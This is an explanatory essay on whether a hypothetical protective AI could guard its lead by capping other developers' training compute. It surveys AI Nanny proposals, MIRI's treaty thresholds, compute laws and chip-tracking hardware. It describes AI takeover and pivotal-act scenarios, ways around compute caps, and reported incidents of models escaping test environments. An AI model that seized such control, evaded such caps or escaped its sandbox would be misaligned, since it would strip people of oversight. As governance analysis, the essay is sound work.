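# Capping only the largest AI training runs to protect a catastrophe-blocking AI

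## Why a protective AI might limit other developers' training runs

A protective AI is an advanced AI system with a limited mandate to prevent specified catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered pathogen, while people decide everything else. Nobody has built one. Writers on AI safety have discussed the idea since at least 2011, sometimes under the names "guardian" and "AI Nanny", as a way to get humanity through a period when many groups can make very dangerous technology. A compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Most proposals for such caps leave enforcement to governments, but a protective AI might need to enforce one too.

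A protective AI stays effective only while it has no rival, meaning an AI outside its authority that could overpower it or cause a catastrophe despite it, for example by acting faster than it can respond. A rival might defeat it through a cyberattack on the computers that run it, or by turning its human operators against it. Even a less capable AI could make it fail by helping someone design a pathogen that then gets out. So a protective AI that only waits and responds needs a wide lead over every other system, and it has to keep that lead while other developers improve theirs. One way to keep the lead is to limit other developers' training runs.

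*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) borrows a distinction from the researcher Daniel Dewey between a proactive AI, which prevents the creation of other powerful AIs, and a reactive AI, which lets them appear and steps in only to contain a sudden rise in their abilities. A protective AI that enforced a compute cap would be proactive about training runs above the cap and reactive about those below it.

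### Origins of the idea

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the best-known version of the protective AI. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that nobody can halt the advance of technology, that small groups can do more and more damage, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch over it all. He wanted to buy time before a "Singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than people begin to drive events. He thought a mildly superhuman AI meant to keep order would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman one that reliably stayed benevolent. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for using the AI to prevent the Singularity permanently.

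The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes. Goertzel described this as "not too dramatically" above the human level, which seems an understatement. It would draw on surveillance systems covering both the internet and the physical world, and it would control a massive force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and building automation systems. Its designers would give it explicit goals and strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people told it that it was misreading its goals. It would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability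 to do all this. Within 200 years it would cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel called the figure of 200 somewhat arbitrary, and if the hard problems were still unsolved by then, people might launch the Nanny again.

Two items on that list matter most for rivals, and they are in tension. The inhibition against rapid self-improvement keeps the Nanny's capabilities roughly fixed while other developers are free to advance theirs. Goertzel accepted this as a temporary limitation to keep the system's behaviour predictable. The duty to prevent threatening technologies then has to compensate, and it has no obvious limit. Because the Nanny also aims to end disease and scarcity, and its methods include monitoring everything, strong encryption and almost any AI research could count as threats to its work. A compute cap would replace this open-ended duty with a numerical threshold,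 which is its main attraction for anyone who wants the mandate to stay narrow.

Goertzel argued that the Nanny could notice a rival in time, much as a highly intelligent person can supervise the creative projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison works well enough if the people under supervision have only their own brains to think with, but less well if they have AI systems close to the Nanny's level. Goertzel's reply to a different objection partly concedes this, since it implies that the whole design depends on nobody building the Nanny's equal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel responded that the argument applies to AIs competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals unless someone slipped past its defences and built one.

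One objection to building the Nanny at all is that making it safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in making a fully "friendly" superhuman AI. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, attributes this view to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. If they are right, building the Nanny first would give developers no extra time, since anyone able to build it safely could go straight to building the friendly AI.

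In *Narrow AI Nanny*, the futurist Alexey Turchin tried to design around the objection by proposing a guardian without general intelligence, which would rely on access to huge amounts of data and would not improve itself. Under the plan, a group first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over all its competitors, and knows that it has done so. It then uses the advantage to take over the world. Next, it sets up a global surveillance system, the "AI Police", to control every possible source of global risk, including biological weapons, nuclear weapons and unauthorised AI research. Finally, it either bans advanced AI research or lets it advance slowly along some safe path. Turchin thought the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower was most likely to attempt this, and expected the advantage to last perhaps no more than a year. He presented the plan as the logical course for a hypothetical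 rational agent but did not recommend it. He called its implementation potentially "both dangerous and immoral", since it amounts to starting a war against everyone else.

The AI Police would mostly watch people. Turchin wanted monitoring instruments in every research centre capable of building dangerous AI, and software to identify suspicious researchers in advance, much as some police forces have tried to predict crime from social networks. A compute cap would shift most of that attention to machines, and a much simpler system might be able to enforce it. Turchin and colleagues later sorted AI Nannies into four levels, the lowest of which is a distributed surveillance system that has little intelligence of its own but can still enforce a universal ban on self-improving AI. Such a system could plausibly count chips. Because it could not outwit a rival, it would depend more heavily than a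 strong enforcer on the cap letting nothing dangerous through. A strong enforcer could survive a few mistakes, but it brings back the problem that Muehlhauser and Salamon raised.

An outright limit on computing hardware, enforced by an AI, came up in 2021 in the comments on a written debate between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected that once someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), only a few groups would have it for the first three months to two years. After that, he thought, too many would have it, and one of them would destroy the world. He concluded that somebody would have to use an early AGI for a "pivotal act", one that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects. The discussion turned to destroying every chip factory on Earth. Yudkowsky did not count that as pivotal,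 because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to run AGI on the old chips.

Yudkowsky's example of a sufficient act was an AI-designed swarm of nanomachines that melted the existing farms of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and then prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. That would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". It amounts to an extremely strict compute cap enforced by an AI, and it would affect much more than training, since data centres also need many networked GPUs to run finished models. Yudkowsky called melting all GPUs an unrealistic example, chosen to show how drastic a sufficient act would have to be, and said that releasing nanomachines safely into the open world would itself be a huge problem of AI control. People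 also dispute whether any group should act alone in this way.

Two years later, Yudkowsky proposed a cap enforced by humans. His essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* calls for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for a ceiling on training computation that falls as algorithms improve. With complete freedom to write the law, he might have exempted AIs trained only on biology problems and not on text from the internet, but he would have dropped that exemption if it complicated matters. Most of the detailed work on compute limits also assumes that states or treaty bodies would enforce them. Its findings about chips and training runs should also apply to an AI enforcer, though its assumptions about courts, fines and willing signatories may not.

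### Why the limit falls on compute

A limit has to fall on something developers need and cannot easily hide. Turchin and colleagues looked for a scarce "commodity" of this kind and considered supercomputers, programmers, knowledge, chip factories, internet access and electricity. Most of these make poor targets, because anyone can copy knowledge, programmers can work almost anywhere, and the whole economy runs on electricity and the internet. Chip factories are the rarest, with about 200 in the world when the paper appeared, each costing billions of dollars. But closing them would stop the supply of all new computers, and might still not be enough because very many graphics cards already exist. Large data centres and supercomputers are also fairly rare; together with scientific centres and internet hubs, they numbered in the thousands. A home computer with no network connection, by contrast,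 probably could not support advanced AI. A compute cap tries to set a limit somewhere in the wide range between the home computer and the giant data centre.

It takes some arithmetic to see how wide that space is. A current AI model consists mainly of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them in two stages. In pre-training, usually the larger stage, the model processes an enormous body of text or other data, cut into small pieces called tokens, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the data a little better. In post-training, developers refine the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems or answers that people prefer. Running the finished model is called inference.

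Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is a total, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The difference matters for a cap because a slow machine can reach any total if it runs for long enough. A limit on machine speed will therefore affect different people than a limit on the size of training runs.

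For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the training compute C:

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting steps. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token.

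For a model with 100 billion (10¹¹) parameters trained on 10 trillion (10¹³) tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the number format common in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, and a cluster of 10,000 working together would need between two and three weeks.

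The proposal relies on the largest training runs needing so much hardware that an enforcer has a fair chance of noticing them. Ten thousand AI training chips cost hundreds of millions of dollars and draw about seven megawatts of power. They also need cooling, a fast network between them and a building to house them. Most AI research needs far less hardware. Theorists don't need a cluster, and a great many experiments run on a handful of chips.

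Even Yudkowsky's limit of one networked GPU would leave people able to train language models of some ability. One H100 running for a year at the same efficiency as the run in the example performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, close to a five-hundredth of that run's total. That is enough to train a model of 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens.

### Three conditions for the cap to work

A cap on the largest training runs protects a protective AI only if three things are true:

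1. Dangerous rivals need large runs.
2. An enforcer can find large runs and stop them.
3. Work below the line stays harmless.

The claim that dangerous rivals need large runs means that training an AI able to defeat the protective AI, or to cause a catastrophe despite it, takes more compute than the cap allows. General ability has tended to rise with training compute, so the claim is plausible for a rival that would have to match the protective AI in general ability. It is less plausible for a specialised system that is good at one dangerous thing. This makes Yudkowsky's idea of exempting biology models look odd, because a protective AI with a mandate to prevent pandemics would have reason to worry about those models in particular.

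Finding a run helps little unless the enforcer stops it before it finishes. Training the model in the example takes thousands of chips, but its 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up only 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Once the run is over, anyone with a copy can run the model on a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. A cap also does nothing about models that developers finished before it took effect. If one of those is already a dangerous rival, the protective AI has to deal with it by other means.

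All the work that the cap permits must stay harmless for as long as the cap lasts. A small run may be safe today, but years of unrestricted research could make small runs more productive or add new abilities to existing models. Goertzel's 200 years would leave a long time for this to happen. His Nanny must also hand over to a more intelligent AI at the end of its term, so the cap would eventually need a way to let someone build what it forbids.

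A lower cap makes it more likely that a dangerous rival would have to exceed it, and leaves less below it that could become harmful. But the protective AI would also have to find many more runs, on smaller and less conspicuous clusters, and the cap would restrict more of the ordinary research it was meant to leave alone. If the cap were set at one networked GPU, very little of that research could continue.

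## Setting and counting a training compute threshold

How low the cap has to be depends on what it must guarantee. An absolute standard requires that no AI trained below the cap could cause one of the catastrophes the protective AI exists to prevent. Under a relative standard, an AI trained below the cap might be dangerous but must always be weaker than the protective AI.

### Absolute and relative standards

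The relative standard usually permits far more training. As an invented example, suppose developers used 10²⁷ FLOP to train the protective AI, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. An absolute standard then puts the cap below 10²⁵ FLOP. If a tenfold advantage in training compute is enough to keep the protective AI ahead, a relative standard puts the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap would widen if the protective AI improved, because it could then stay ahead of stronger rivals, while the skill needed to make a pathogen would not change.

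A relative standard is also easier to set than an absolute one, because the protective AI's developers know how much compute they used and can test their system against others. An absolute standard requires knowing which level of ability is dangerous before any AI reaches it.

The weakness of the relative standard is that superior ability helps mainly in a direct contest. If a rival tries to break into the computers that run the protective AI, the more capable system will probably win. Releasing a pathogen involves no such contest. Let h be the time between the start of a rival's harmful project and the point where nobody can undo the harm, d the time the protective AI takes to notice the project, and r the time it then needs to stop it. The protective AI succeeds only if

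d + r < h

More intelligence shortens r, and perhaps d, but it may not help much if the protective AI can't see the decisive steps. A rival could spend an afternoon giving instructions to someone with a laboratory, who then works alone for two months and releases the result. If the protective AI first learns of this from hospital admissions, it has already failed, however much more capable it is than the rival. A cap on training also doesn't limit how many copies of a weaker model people run at once.

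So a relative standard is enough only for harms that the protective AI can detect in advance and interrupt. A mandate that covers pandemics includes harms that the AI cannot detect or interrupt in this way, and a single cap for all models would therefore have to meet the absolute standard.

The choice of threshold also depends on the protective AI's design. If it improves itself only slowly, as Goertzel's Nanny would, a relative cap would have to come down as other developers found better methods. The distributed surveillance system that Turchin and colleagues described has less general ability than chatbots that people have used for years, so a relative standard would forbid those chatbots. Such a system needs an absolute standard and some other protection against attacks.

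### Thresholds in existing law

Several governments have written compute thresholds into law, but all of them trigger duties rather than forbid training. "Frontier model" refers to whichever general-purpose systems are most capable at the time. Lawmakers have defined the term by compute, at 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

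| Threshold | Rule | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| 10²⁶ operations | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Report training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests to the federal government |
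| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53, in force since 2026 | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents; with annual revenue above $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework |

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic proposed a trigger that combines a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with a test of the developer's revenue or spending. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

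Order 14110 also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Yudkowsky considered the opposite, an exemption for biology models. Separate, lower thresholds for dangerous specialities are one way around the problem of a single cap, because the general threshold can stay high.

SB 53 places light duties on developers. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the law sets no particular standards for what they disclose. They must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per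 violation.

Before SB 53 passed, an expert working group convened by the governor considered several possible triggers in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to a summary in the Open Legal Blog Archive, the report said training compute may be the "most attractive option" and warned that thresholds based on the developer, such as headcount, could miss important companies. SB 53 still uses revenue, but only to add duties for developers who have already crossed the compute threshold.

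California has not yet published a conclusion on whether 10²⁶ is still the right number. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year. Under the terms set out in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. The department took comments until the end of May 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's register entry for the report, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August 2026.

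Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a separate review in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists four topics: auditors inside AI companies, independent verification of safety documents, a "kill switch" and a broader definition of reportable incidents. The resulting recommendations, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), went further by proposing a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. This would be an actual cap, but on a kind of research rather than an amount of compute.

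The Department of Technology has to keep the legal definition matched to models "at the frontier", so the compute threshold that triggers the law should rise as developers train larger models. A protective cap that meets an absolute standard can't rise with the frontier, because a level of ability that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when most developers have passed it. The legislature partly recognised this in its finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

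A badly set threshold also does more harm under a cap than under a reporting rule. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition would burden fairly benign models with unnecessary regulation. Under a reporting rule, that burden is mostly paperwork. A cap set too low deprives people of useful models, and one set too high could allow a model that causes the catastrophe.

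### MIRI's proposed cap

The most detailed proposal for an actual cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. The rules on training are:

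- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train one.
- Developers must declare any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get approval in advance, and the governing body can monitor or pause it.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval.
- People may go on using models that developers trained before the agreement, whatever their size, and may post-train them up to the 10²³ limit.

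The treaty allows for exceptions, such as for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the parties can change the numbers later. The main cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. It is also below the training compute of two models anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 from China (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

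*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains these numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit what AIs can do, but it proposes limiting training compute because developers can calculate that in advance. They can measure a model's abilities only after training it, when it may be too late to contain. The aim is to allow the most advanced AI possible without substantially raising catastrophic risk. MIRI writes that "nobody knows" how high a cap would be too high. Nor does anybody know how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can automate AI research.

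This ignorance may seem odd, since AI companies routinely predict the results of large runs from small ones. They do it with scaling laws, which relate compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss L falls with compute C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

when developers spend the compute efficiently. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Nobody can read off from an 11 per cent lower loss whether a model can plan a cyberattack. To do that, a forecaster would have to connect loss to scores on some test, and then connect the test to abilities in the real world, which MIRI considers notoriously difficult. The laws also assume that algorithms and the quality of the data stay the same.

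MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins, and that 10²² FLOP is too little even with methods developed secretly afterwards. The second bet is necessary because nobody would monitor runs below 10²² FLOP, whereas inspectors would check approved runs for forbidden new methods.

MIRI set its threshold cautiously. Companies have said they cannot rule out that their models substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and MIRI thinks AIs might carry out frontier research on their own within a couple of years. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. MIRI also allowed for a delay of one or two years before the agreement takes effect, during which better algorithms would make each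 FLOP more productive.

Ease of detection favors a higher threshold, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. MIRI chose not to weigh this heavily, which is reasonable for a group deciding what would be safe, but an AI enforcing the cap would still have to detect the smaller runs. The 10²² threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident.

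MIRI's cap follows an absolute standard, since the plan includes no protective AI. It could also meet a relative standard if the protective AI were among the most capable models at the start and everyone else stayed below that level. But without an exemption, the 10²³ limit on post-training would also apply to the protective AI, so its developers could do little to repair or improve it. Scher and colleagues provide a legal framework for changing the rules. An AI enforcing a cap on everyone except itself would need an equivalent framework, and people would have good reason to want control over it.

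The exemption for older models looks riskier now than when MIRI proposed it. MIRI judged that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. But in November 2026, the California governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on training are no longer enough once a model exists that can cause catastrophic harm simply by running.

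### How long it takes to reach a threshold

For an enforcer, a threshold means a certain number of chips running for a certain time:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful speed of each chip)

An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, its useful speed is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 100,000 perform 4 × 10¹⁹.

| Total training compute | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
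|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's cap) | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU trigger) | 50 years | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California trigger) | 495 years | 29 days |

The larger cluster has a peak of about 10²⁰ operations per second, the level at which Order 14110 required owners to report a cluster. It passes MIRI's cap within a working day, so an enforcer relying on weekly reports would learn of the run too late.

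MIRI gives a much shorter time for the small cluster: 730 days for 16 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. It does not state the chip speed this assumes, but it works out to about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, two and a half times the speed in the table. That is almost exactly the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, and no real training run keeps every chip at its peak for two years. It is also almost exactly half the peak for 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. The 8-bit explanation is more likely, since Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed when they estimate the cost of training runs.

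The number 16 comes from another rule in the treaty, which bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored facility. A cluster at that limit would need two years to reach the main cap. MIRI notes that a training run that long would be unprecedented and might be detected.

The lower thresholds take much less time to reach. At the same speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is supposed to begin, in about a week, and the post-training limit of 10²³ in 73 days. Someone could therefore download a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, use up the post-training allowance in about ten weeks, and then continue on hardware that the treaty doesn't require anyone to monitor. Post-training often uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so this would probably take longer than ten weeks, but still far less than two years. MIRI concedes that clusters of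 this size probably can't be monitored reliably.

### What counts towards the total

Two methods of counting the FLOP in a training run can give different answers. The first uses the model's design and the formula C ≈ 6ND from the previous section. The second multiplies the number of chips by their actual speed and the running time. Even for an ordinary run, the results may differ by a third, because many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This raises the work done from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

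The formula can also give a wrong estimate if the enforcer uses the wrong N, because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has about 117 billion parameters but uses about 5 billion for each token, so putting the larger number into the formula would overestimate its training compute more than twentyfold.

Whoever sets the threshold must also decide which stages of training count toward it. SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program makes successful behaviour more likely. Generating the attempts takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from them takes about 6. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts,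 and the developer trains it on the best tenth. The learning takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is within MIRI's post-training limit. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is twice the limit, so whether the run is legal depends on whether generation counts as training.

Synthetic data, or training text written by another AI, raises the same question on a larger scale. The recitals of the EU AI Act include synthetic data generation in a model's total. This can make a large difference, because generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model, while training on a token takes 6 FLOP per parameter of the trained model. If both models process the same number of tokens, generation takes more compute than training when the generating model is more than three times the size of the trained model. If the enforcer doesn't count generation, a developer can transfer much of a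 large model's skill to a small one and report only the small model's training. Counting it requires tracing where the data came from, which is hard because a great deal of AI-written text is already on the internet.

Compute is even harder to count when developers reuse models. If each developer's count starts at zero, ten companies could improve the same model in turn, each staying just under the post-training limit, and together add nearly ten times the permitted amount. To prevent this, the count has to stay with the model and every copy of it. Under looser European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁴, which is more than MIRI would allow for an entire new model. The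 one-third threshold may be a sensible way to assign regulatory duties, but using it in a cap would leave a large amount of training uncounted.

Both SB 53 and Order 14110 count "integer or floating-point operations", so developers can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer operations. The 6ND formula also gives the same total for 8-bit and 16-bit training. But an enforcer who can see only the chips has to guess the number format and how busy the chips are. If 16 H100s have run for 730 days, the total could be 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed MIRI uses or 4 × 10²³ at the speed in the table.

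Under existing laws, developers do most of the counting themselves, and regulators or courts can settle disputes afterwards. An AI enforcer would have to decide during the run, when it might have only hours to act. Its makers would need to settle all these questions in advance. Otherwise the AI would have to settle them itself, and it would keep much of the discretion that a numerical cap was supposed to remove.

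### A first filter or a ban

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that regulators need a way to find the few models that deserve close attention, and that every alternative to compute has a worse defect. Tests of dangerous abilities track risk more closely, but they are hard to do well and need a trained model. The number of users is known only after release. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, and outsiders can check it. Compute also tends to rise with both ability and cost, so a threshold mostly spares small developers. The Institute for Law & AI took a similar view in its comments on California's draft report. It called compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and recommended combining them with capability tests, exemptions and tiered duties.

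Because training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler think regulators should use it to select models for scrutiny but not rely on it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. A compute cap relies on training compute alone to impose the most severe precaution, a ban.

MIRI argues in its defence that scrutiny comes too late if the finished model is already uncontrollable, or if someone copies it before the tests are over. This is a good argument against a scheme that tests only finished models, but it is weaker if an enforcer can pause a run and test the model at intermediate points, as the governing body could do in MIRI's monitored band. A protective AI might be able to do this faster and more often than human inspectors. It would still need reliable tests, and MIRI points out that testers often fail to draw out everything a model can do.

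In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker rejects the premise that a compute number can identify risky models, and calls the thresholds then in use shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models regularly outperform larger ones as data and training methods improve. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at which scale, so there is little evidence that a model becomes more dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute also leaves out much of what makes a finished product capable, such as its access to tools and the compute it uses for each answer. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) similarly argues that legal definitions based on compute may become unsustainable as training grows more efficient.

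Part of this criticism does not apply to a cap. A cap is an absolute standard, so risk need not rise abruptly at the line, and nobody needs to know exactly where the danger begins, as long as everything below the cap is safe. But that condition is very demanding. A reporting rule that misses one dangerous model still does some good by catching others, whereas a protective cap may fail completely the first time it misses one. The less anyone knows about how risk relates to compute, the lower the cap has to be, and the more harmless models it forbids. Hooker's objections are therefore a reason to expect a safe cap to forbid many harmless models, though they do not show that a safe cap is impossible.

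Her remedy is to combine compute with other measures of risk and to replace fixed thresholds with ones that move as the field does, so that regulators can concentrate on the few models that stand out. That makes sense for inspectors with limited time, but it would not suit a cap, because the cap would rise whenever developers bought more chips.

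## Finding and limiting AI chips through hardware

An enforcer can track hardware instead of relying on developers' own figures. Someone has to manufacture, sell, install and power the chips for a large training run, and the enforcer can record or restrict the chips at each step.

### From the factory to the data centre

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips with features below 14 nanometres, and that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced processors. The fast memory that AI chips need and the machines that print their circuits also come from a handful of suppliers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, therefore expects new chips to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold.

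Controlling chip factories can limit how many chips exist but not how they are used, so the enforcer also needs sale records. A registry would give each advanced chip an identifier and record every change of owner until the chip was destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, already gathers some of this information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites an article in The Information reporting that Nvidia now asks "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for lists of their customers before allocating any chips.

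A cap matters only once someone gathers many chips together. Order 14110's reporting rule for clusters started at roughly 100,000 H100s. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 sets a much lower limit. As Faisal describes it, a data centre abroad needs a US licence if it supplies Chinese-headquartered firms with more than 12 million points of processing performance. US export rules normally score a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks, so even this limit is too high to enforce that cap.

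Cloud companies could do part of the counting, because they already record chip-hours for billing. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at the same efficiency. A provider could add up each customer's hours and raise a warning at, say, half that figure, without looking at code or data. This works only if providers pool their records, and it does not cover developers who own their chips.

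Electricity use is a cruder signal. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of MIRI's cap, and drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly as much as a large supermarket. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws nearly fifty times as much and is far harder to overlook. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

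### What the chips can measure or block

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to AI chips that reports or limits where or how people use the chips. Five kinds matter most for a cap.

**Location verification.** A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of t seconds puts the chip within a distance

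d ≤ ct ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, and several servers together can narrow the area. The researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whom Ansari cites, estimated that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as achievable in the near term.

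The location check blocks nothing unless designers link it to a lock that disables a chip outside its permitted region. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the check's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is precise enough for export law, which usually depends on which country a chip is in, but a cap's enforcer needs to know whether the chip is in a registered data centre or an unregistered one across town.

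A chip with a **metered licence** counts its own operations against an allowance and needs a new signed licence when the allowance runs out. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip, and each controls circuitry the chip needs to work. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand of them would take up to 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. A gentler scheme slows an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then need 29 days to reach MIRI's cap instead of seven hours.

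A licence can work even when the enforcer has lost track of the chip, because the enforcer only has to refuse to renew the licence. But the meter counts the operations on each chip, while the cap applies to the operations used to train a model. If 10,000 chips each have an allowance of 10²⁰ FLOP, their owner can use the combined 10²⁴ FLOP on one model or spread it over 10,000 harmless experiments. The enforcer needs other evidence to know which the owner did. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter against a determined opponent, and a secure version still needs research.

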